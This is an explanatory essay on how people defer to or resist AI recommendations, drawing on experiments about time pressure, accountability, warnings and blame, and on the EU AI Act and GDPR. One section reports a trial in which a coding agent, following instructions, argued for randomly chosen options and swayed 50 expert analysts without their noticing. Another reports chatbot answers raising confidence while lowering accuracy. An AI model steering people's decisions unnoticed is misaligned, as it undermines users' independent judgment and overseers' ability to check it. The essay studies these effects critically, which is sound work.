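In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer made less difference here. When the AI's recommendation came first, overreliance was 51% without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had already worked against the timer stayed fast in later blocks without it. The researchers suggest that these people had learned a quick way of doing the task and kept using it.

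Practice could explain some of this, because nobody in the first experiment did all four blocks without a timer, but it is unlikely to explain everything. In the second experiment, people who saw the AI first and never had a timer averaged 76 seconds per alien, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed blocks of the first, and they had 20 minutes to practise too. If habits formed under pressure do persist, a hospital's existing triage nurses may keep accepting recommendations as quickly as before, even after it hires more.

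### Does slowing people down help?

Making people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is one way to enforce a delay. With the timer, it added 14 seconds per alien and reduced overreliance from 59% to 44%. Without the timer, it made no clear difference to time spent or overreliance, perhaps because people were already working through the puzzle before they looked at the advice.

The benefit may also depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided the people who received a mixture of formats under the timer into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles, those who overrelied more were 55% accurate when the AI's recommendation came first and 70% accurate when they had to answer first. Those who overrelied less did about equally well either way, so the time they spent answering first was mostly wasted.

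These results don't show that delay itself improves decisions, because people who answer first also have to solve the puzzle. To separate the effects of waiting and solving, an experiment would need a third group that sees the recommendation at once but can't accept it for 14 seconds. If that group overrelied as much as people with no delay, the improvement would come from solving the puzzle rather than from waiting.

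The effect of a time limit also seems to depend on when it applies. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Shortening the time before the first answer didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI, while shortening the time to revise usually reduced it. People short of time may keep whichever answer they have first, which means deferring to the AI if its answer is already on the screen, or ignoring it if they have just worked out their own. This would help explain why, as Rosbach and colleagues note, some studies have found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others less.

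### Customers in a queue

A long queue adds a different kind of pressure, because a person can spend as long as she likes on one case if she accepts the consequences for the others. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) created such a queue in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Algorithm Reliance*. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's article about the research, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

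Snyder and colleagues had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes, then picked one of eight others. In some versions of the experiment, they could click a button that showed and selected an algorithm's choice. The algorithm used the same four ratings and a database of other people's ratings. Participants earned more when customers liked the joke and got it quickly, counting time in the queue. Under the high load, a customer arrived every eight seconds on average. A participant who took ten seconds per customer would serve 30 in a five-minute round while about 37 arrived, and would earn nothing for those still waiting at the end.

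Both a higher load and a better algorithm made people more willing to use the algorithm's choices. People with the better algorithm recommended better jokes than people without an algorithm, while those with the worse one recommended slightly worse jokes. Only people with both a high load and the better algorithm were faster than people without an algorithm. In later rounds, this group increasingly defaulted to the algorithm and worked especially quickly.

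The other groups would have earned more by working faster. The University of Michigan's article describes them as reluctant to use the algorithm to make fast decisions. They may have spent the extra time weighing its advice, but they could equally have been rereading the jokes. They had little to weigh the advice against, since the algorithm had the same four ratings and far more data about other people's tastes. When the algorithm is better and people have no independent evidence, extra time does little to help them catch its mistakes.

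Like load, the way an algorithm is described can speed up acceptance. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier working paper, the same researchers found that people relied on an algorithm more when its benefits were described in abstract terms. A manager who wants a shorter queue might be tempted to describe an algorithm this way, but people would then accept its mistakes faster too.

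### When following the advice creates work

Accepting the algorithm's choice was the quick option for Snyder and colleagues' participants. In other jobs, acting on a recommendation takes more work than ignoring it. A nurse who follows a sepsis alert has to examine the patient, so she may respond to fewer alerts as they become more frequent.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, include this possibility in a model of judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Each judge has a decision she would make alone. When an algorithm recommends something else, she follows it with a probability that Raji and Liu call her responsiveness, *J*. In a simple version of their "capacity constraint" model,

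$$J = b - a\,h$$

where *b* is her starting responsiveness, *h* is the share of her cases so far in which the algorithm showed her a high-risk prediction, and *a* is how strongly those predictions wear her down. If *b* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.3, a judge who has seen high-risk predictions in 20% of her cases follows 54% of the recommendations she disagrees with. If she has seen them in 60%, she follows 42%.

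In the model, responsiveness depends on the mix of predictions, not the number of cases. A judge with six high-risk predictions in ten cases has the same responsiveness as one with 60 in 100, although the second is much busier. A low *J* also doesn't mean that a judge deliberates more, since she may be overriding the algorithm out of fatigue.

An experiment that shows a judge the algorithm's predictions in only some of her cases can therefore overstate how often she would follow the algorithm if the court used it in every case. Suppose the algorithm rates 40% of defendants as high risk. A judge who sees every prediction has a responsiveness of 0.48. If she sees only half of them, *h* falls to 0.2 and her responsiveness rises to 0.54.

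Raji and Liu illustrated the model with data from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw risk scores in even-numbered cases. They created hypothetical judges who behaved as the model assumes, and found that lowering the threshold for a high-risk prediction reduced the algorithm's effect on decisions. That result follows from the assumption, so it isn't evidence that real judges behave this way. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that some researchers have found that people rely too much on algorithms when resources are short. Both patterns could occur if people under pressure tend to choose whichever option takes less work.

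### What decision times at work can show

Hospitals and employers often have computer logs of when a case arrived and when someone decided it, but the time between the two is a poor measure of thinking time because it includes waiting. In Snyder and colleagues' experiment, a customer who waited 15 seconds in the queue and got five seconds of attention would have the same recorded total as a customer who didn't wait and got 20 seconds of attention. Levin and colleagues reported shorter emergency visits, but this doesn't show whether nurses spent less time on each triage decision.

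Even when the time spent on the decision screen is logged, an average is not enough, because it doesn't show how that time was divided among patients. A nurse who spends 60 seconds on each of ten patients has the same average as one who spends ten seconds on nine of them and eight and a half minutes on the tenth. The second nurse may be rushing, or she may have correctly picked out the one recommendation that needed checking.

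Comparing how long people spend on right and wrong recommendations is more informative. In a study of clinical annotation by Levy and others, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people took longer over cases where the AI was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right. The extra time suggests that they noticed a problem, but they didn't always solve it. Those cases may also have been harder for people without AI.

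Comparing fast workers with slow ones is less reliable. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more also answered faster, and call the relationship highly significant. But the correlations they give are −0.04 and −0.02, which can't be significant in groups of about 136 people, so the figures are probably misprints or some other statistic. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that slowing the fast workers down would help, since they may be fast because they trust the AI.

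A hospital could learn more by comparing the same nurses at busy and quiet times. If they accept more recommendations when the waiting room is full, caseload may be making them defer. But patients on busy evenings differ from those on quiet mornings, and the AI may be more accurate for some of them than for others. The hospital would need to compare similar patients and have someone independently review a random sample of the recommendations. Then it could see whether nurses with more time reject more of the wrong recommendations or just take longer to accept them.

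## Can incentives, responsibility or legal duties make people check?

A nurse needs a reason to check a recommendation, as well as the time to do it. Money can be one. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. But a hospital can pay for right decisions only if it finds out which ones were right, and it often doesn't. So instead of paying, employers and lawmakers mostly hold people accountable for their decisions, warn them that the system makes mistakes, or give them a legal duty to oversee it.

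### Having to answer for a decision

In psychology, accountability usually means expecting to explain one's decisions to someone else. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises experiments from the 1980s in which people who expected to explain themselves gave less weight to the first information they received and thought in more complex ways. It also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. A recruiter who knows that her manager admires the ranking software, for example, can most easily satisfy him by agreeing with it.

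Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested how accountability affects people's use of automated aids in a flight simulation. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people showed less automation bias when the researchers made them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

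Making people accountable had less effect on professionals. In their 1998 cockpit experiment, Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were, with no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern from parallel studies of students and pilots. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, or conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little.

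### Warning people about errors

Kupfer and colleagues compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants and linked to each one's qualifications and a transcript of their conversation with a chatbot. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who didn't meet an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it didn't recognise. People could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' pages.

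Everyone read how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. Another group read that European law required them to check, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
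|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on transcripts, second job | 15.2 | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. The warned group scored significantly higher than people who got only the basic instructions on four of 18 measures, including the two in the table. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any of them, though that group reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest accountability may work only when people must answer for how they decide, not just for the outcome. This doesn't fully explain the result, because their participants expected questions about their reasoning. Another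 possible explanation is that people in an experiment expect someone to evaluate them whatever their instructions.

Neither instruction significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose. The group with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. Some of the extra checking went into transcripts about personality, which couldn't reveal the planted mistakes. The warned group spent slightly less time on the applicants' main pages than the group with basic instructions (244 seconds compared with 285 for the second job).

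The warned group did rate its own decisions more highly. But two of the four statements in that rating scale were about considering all the information and accepting ratings without checking them, so the scale partly measured checking again.

Kupfer and colleagues also varied how the dashboard presented its ratings. Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single percentage spent less time on the overview page (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job), perhaps because there was less to read. They didn't check less elsewhere or choose worse applicants.

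The researchers nevertheless recommend warnings and less condensed data as ways to improve decisions. This has some support, since people who spent more time on the applicants' pages, or opened more of them, chose more suitable applicants (correlations between 0.28 and 0.49). But able or conscientious people might both examine applicants more closely and choose better, and the randomly assigned instructions, which are a better test, didn't improve choices. The researchers also excluded four people who were unusually fast at both tasks, who may have been the ones who deferred most.

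A general warning didn't protect Skitka's students either. They knew their aid could err but still followed most of its wrong instructions. More thorough training may work better. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because people who make an omission error have no instruction to question. Kupfer and colleagues also cite experiments from 2006 to 2012 in which people relied less on a system after seeing it fail during training.

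### When others can see who relies on the AI

People may also want to look competent, and being accurate isn't always the way to do that. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork to categorise images. For each image, they chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They knew that a human-resources specialist would evaluate them and that 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for double the pay. Some knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

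When switching to the AI's advice was visible, workers did it on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and they didn't become better at choosing when to switch. They switched less even though they knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist knew of their good record on Upwork didn't help.

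Their worry had some basis. Almog later had returning workers evaluate one another, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. These evaluators penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. But avoiding the AI would still have been a bad strategy. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points when switching fell by 4.3, so three fewer switches meant about 1.9 more wrong answers, which evaluators would have penalised more heavily than the three switches.

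People can follow AI less when they know someone will evaluate how they use it, even if the evaluation doesn't affect their pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people classify 50 blurred images and then join a short video call to hear whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This half switched to the AI's answer on about 39.5% of images, compared with 44% for the others, and was 2.7 percentage points less accurate. Almog estimates that the extra answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time, while the AI was right 85% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, the effect came from participants who weren't white, but there were only about 84 of them.

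The AI was more accurate than the participants in both experiments, so people who relied on it less in order to look independent became less accurate. With a poor system, relying on it less could have improved their decisions.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

Many workplaces create the opposite pressure by requiring people to justify departing from the AI but not agreeing with it. A nurse who overrides a recommended triage level may have to type a reason, and her override is on record if the patient deteriorates. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she can say that most nurses would have done the same.

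Suppose a case has two possible answers, and the nurse thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*. She expects blame *B*<sub>f</sub> if she follows a wrong recommendation and *B*<sub>o</sub> if she overrides a right one, and justifying any override costs her *J*. If she only wants to avoid blame and trouble, she overrides when

$$q\,B_f > (1-q)\,B_o + J, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{B_o + J}{B_f + B_o}$$

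With equal blame and no need to justify herself, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right, which minimizes her mistakes. If *B*<sub>f</sub> is 4, *B*<sub>o</sub> is 10 and *J* is 1, she overrides only when she is at least 79% sure that the AI is wrong.

In 100 cases where she is 70% sure the AI is wrong, and her confidence is accurate, following it leads to 70 mistakes and 280 units of blame. Overriding it leads to only 30 mistakes but a burden of 400 units, 300 from blame and 100 from justifying her decisions. She therefore protects herself by following the AI, even though she makes 40 more mistakes.

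She has no reason to check if a closer look could make her at most 70% sure that the AI is wrong, because she would need to be 79% sure to change her decision. Holding her more strictly to account may not help, because multiplying all three numbers by ten leaves that threshold unchanged.

The workers in Almog's study faced the reverse imbalance. If every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and every switch to the AI's answer adds a penalty of one third, a worker in a two-answer task should keep her own answer whenever she thinks it has more than a 33% chance of being right. She would then reject the AI's answer even when she thought it was nearly twice as likely to be right as her own.

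Researchers have little direct evidence on how employers distribute blame. Almog cites a 2024 paper by Albright which suggests that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges' reputations when they make visible mistakes. He also cites research on tennis umpires, which found that the prospect of a camera system publicly overruling them changed how serious the consequences of different kinds of mistake were for them. Neither shows how much blame a nurse would face.

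An employer could remove *J* from the comparison by asking for a reason whichever way the nurse decides. In the example, that lowers the threshold only to 71%, because the blame is still unequal. The employer would also have to stop excusing mistakes more readily when the AI recommended them. It could still blame the nurse more for sending a sick patient home than for admitting a healthy one, because sending a sick patient home does more harm.

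### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including many used in policing, hiring and medicine. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organisations that use the systems, called deployers, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

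These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made automation errors as often as people working alone. This suggests that adding a second person may not help, but the crew members worked together, whereas the Act requires separate checks.

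Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They object that it puts the duty to address this bias on providers, who control only some of its causes. A provider can redesign the screen or rewrite the instructions, for example, but can't reduce a nurse's workload. They argue that courts could plausibly interpret Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes they control.

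Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers cannot meet the duty to enable awareness just by including a notice in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a notice may have no effect. Kupfer and colleagues' results support this concern, since a fairly explicit warning increased some checking but did not improve choices.

#### Proving that someone deferred

Enforcing the duty would be hard because awareness is a state of mind. Automation bias usually shows only over many decisions, so one bad decision rarely proves it. Rerunning a company's process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of the work, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

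Experts may also disagree about whether the AI was wrong. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software recommends four of the men and three of the women for interview. The provider had promised that women's selection rate would be at least 80% of men's, but here it is 75%. The employer might still consider the list fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If a court can't tell whether the list was unfair, it can't easily find that the recruiter should have rejected it.

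The Act is one-sided too, because it mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret this as a choice to tolerate people's own mistakes more readily than mistakes they copy from a machine. They warn that providers could respond by designing systems that encourage too many overrides. Almog's experiments suggest what harm those overrides might do when a system is usually right.

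Article 14 may not apply to some systems. A provider can decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could give such a system far more influence than its provider intended.

### When is human involvement meaningful?

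Data-protection law already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An employer can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so the protection depends on how much that person has to do.

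European data-protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and that a token gesture is not enough. The American recruiter who told Surati and colleagues that she approved an AI agent's choices "almost blindly" would probably fail this test in Europe.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on a German company's credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the judgment, a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on a score, even if a person had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that following the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. A company could train its recruiters, give them authority and warn them about automation bias, yet still be making automated decisions if its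 rankings determine who gets an interview.

This test is hard to apply for the same reason that deliberation is hard to measure. A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether a recruiter weighed the recommendations, so a court would need evidence of what she examined and whether she overrode the ones she should have.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the GDPR's Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if no person has meaningful involvement in taking it. When assessing whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than the GDPR, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive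 information such as health data, so a lack of meaningful human involvement would usually matter more for a hospital than for an employer.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight expected of them. A government agency can still point to its human reviewers to justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its output, even though that official had no realistic chance of catching the mistake.

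Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. Agencies would then have to submit this justification for public review and democratic approval.

One reply is that people can sometimes oversee algorithms well. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills (2025) of American child-protection workers who decided whether to send an investigator to a family. Their decisions improved when they had an algorithm's recommendation. Managers encouraged them to discuss the recommendation in team meetings and trained them to understand what information they had that the algorithm lacked, since it used only the family's background and not the details of the call. The study is a good counterexample to the claim that oversight always fails, but it fits Green's proposal well, because an agency could use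 such results to justify its system.

Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the AI Act suggests another reply, at least in principle, to Green's worry about legitimacy. If the law requires effective oversight, evidence that reviewers approve everything without looking would count against the company instead of excusing it. But this depends on someone being able to prove that oversight failed, and Laux and Ruschemeier explain why that would be difficult.

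They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, which is close to what Green asks for. But they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to consider this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. However, a company could tick the item for warning recruiters about errors without finding out whether they catch any.

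## Do people weigh a recommendation or find reasons for it afterwards?

Instead of relying on a checklist, an employer could ask each recruiter to write down why she accepted the software's shortlist. A recruiter who weighed the files could do this easily, but so could one who liked the list at a glance and then searched the files for points in its favour. Both made an effort, and both may believe they thought it through.

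Only the first recruiter deliberated. The second was rationalising, which means finding reasons for a conclusion she had already reached.

### Reasons and the feeling of being right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with whatever reason seems plausible, because they can't observe what caused it.

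Rationalisation has limits, though. Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. A recruiter looking for reasons to accept a recommended applicant will still struggle if the applicant lacks a required licence. The recruiter may therefore reject some bad recommendations without properly testing the others.

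Whether people reconsider their first answer seems to depend on how right it feels. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, had people give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. People spent less time reconsidering answers that felt right, and changed them less often. Answers that came quickly also tended to feel more right. A chatbot's answer arrives quickly and reads well, so it might feel right to someone who has no other reason to think it is.

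### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, which carries out several steps of a task by itself. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect.

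Each participant spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped farms, and then recommend whether to extend or end it. The analysis required them to make four decisions, each between two defensible options that could lead to different estimates.

For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions. The options below come from Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

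| Decision | The two options | Choices that matched the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or all equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

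On average, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched it half the time by chance, so the agent didn't determine all of those choices. Suppose that it determined a share *x* of the decisions, that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, and that the coin flip happened to agree with half of the rest. Then

$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) = 0.86, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 0.72$$

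About 72% of the decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. This matches Herdağdelen and colleagues' estimate that the agent's lean changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected participants from being swayed by the agent. Those who took a side before the agent argued for one switched 60% of the time when it favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report on the trial.

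#### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on participants' final recommendations. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. In the main analysis, this difference could be due to chance (p = .069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that even this p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the expected direction.

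By that stage, participants could compare their estimate of the programme's effect with the 3% to 4% improvement that the cooperative needed. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A participant could therefore resist the agent's advice about the programme and still reach a conclusion that depended largely on its four earlier leans, which were set at random.

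#### Why it helps that no choice was wrong

Most experiments on AI advice count how often people accept wrong recommendations, but someone who thinks independently may still accept one because she can't see the mistake. People's agreement with good advice also doesn't prove that the advice influenced them.

The coin flip removes both problems. Neither option was wrong, so participants could not have overlooked a mistake, and the agent's position did not depend on which option suited the data better. If participants chose yield per hectare more often when their agent favoured it, the agent must have influenced them.

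Defensible choices in an analysis can change its conclusion. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used AI agents to repeat an exercise in which 42 research teams had analysed the same immigration data. The agents' reports reached opposing conclusions, yet a majority of independent human experts approved 78% of them. A supervisor who read only the final report would often find nothing to object to, whichever conclusion the agent had favoured.

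### Were the analysts persuaded?

The trial can't show whether participants weighed the agent's arguments, because the 86% would include both people who deliberated and people who deferred. Suppose an analyst has no strong view on how to weight the farms. The agent explains why weighting by production makes sense, and she accepts after checking that this suits the cooperative's question. Another analyst accepts because the agent has already written the code and she wants to move on.

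TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. That is true, but the result can still be harmful. If the first analyst's agent had favoured equal weights, she would probably have found the argument for those convincing instead. She examined a reason for one option but didn't compare it with the best reason for the other. The 60% who switched sides at least had both options in mind, but they too may have switched because the argument was good or because switching was easier than arguing.

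An experiment could help separate these explanations by having some agents argue for their option and others adopt it without comment. If the silent agents were just as influential, persuasion would explain little. A third group could make the best case for each option and then state a preference.

Participants also had less reason to be critical than if the agent had made mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test in which solutions could be invalid. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output, but they completed less of the test. The study is small, but it suggests that experts can be quite critical when there are mistakes to find.

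#### How far to trust the trial

Joren and Tamkin work for Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested, and Herdağdelen was in its fellowship programme. A company that sells AI agents has an interest in how influential and safe they appear, so an independent team should repeat the trial with a different agent. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They could have adapted the plan somewhat to early results, but that can hardly explain an effect of 72 percentage points.

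The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. Participants did a single task for an imaginary client, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' leans.

The analysts who followed the agent may even have done better work than they would have without it. Eleven other analysts chose to work without an agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. But Mediafax reports that the researchers warned against crediting the agent with the whole difference, because the 11 were less experienced on average.

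### How the analysts explained their choices

In a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, participants accurately remembered most of their decisions after the task. But when asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

This resembles the stockings experiment, with the coin flip in place of the position on the table, except that the agent gave the analysts actual reasons. The shoppers' explanations must have left out the real cause, because being on the right is no reason to prefer a pair of stockings. An analyst who repeats one of the agent's arguments may be reporting exactly what convinced her. She leaves out only that a coin flip decided which argument she heard, which she had no way of knowing.

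The 15% figure is also weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems. Someone who has to justify a statistical method normally talks about statistics, and might not mention a human colleague who suggested it either. Their reasons are also bound to overlap somewhat with the agent's, because there are only a few standard arguments for measuring yield per hectare, though the nearly identical wording is harder to explain this way.

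Participants' opinions of their own independence were no more informative. According to Obozrevatel, 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. People who had followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as those who hadn't. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed also felt in control, but the researchers could not measure how much the AI had influenced them.

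### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can sometimes decline to decide, for instance by asking for more information or passing the case to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them.

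The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a replication that used the model's recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, people gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

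| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, stakes explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, stakes repeated at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, stakes repeated | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
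| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the second of these experiments, with no money at stake, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers (those neither right nor declined) from 40% to 87%. That 47-point increase reflects a 30-point fall in declined questions and a 17-point fall in right answers. Some people would have been right without the advice, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

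#### Confidence without knowledge

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 in one of the experiments. Without AI or money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 and people got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, confidence averaged 75.9 and people got 10% right.

The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. But higher confidence alone could explain their results. If people answer whenever they feel more than 50% sure, raising their confidence from 30% to 76% would be enough to make them answer instead of declining. To show that the threshold fell, the researchers would need to test whether people with AI answer more often than equally confident people without it.

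They link the rise in confidence to Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), who found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. People seem to confuse what they can look up with what they know. A search may turn up sources that disagree, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer.

#### What money changed

Putting money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment that repeated the stakes) and got more questions right when they had AI. But AI reduced the share of questions people declined by about the same number of percentage points whether or not money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

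The payment rule helps to explain why the stakes did so little. If a person thinks that she has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth more than declining when

$$0.10\,p - 0.10\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.5$$

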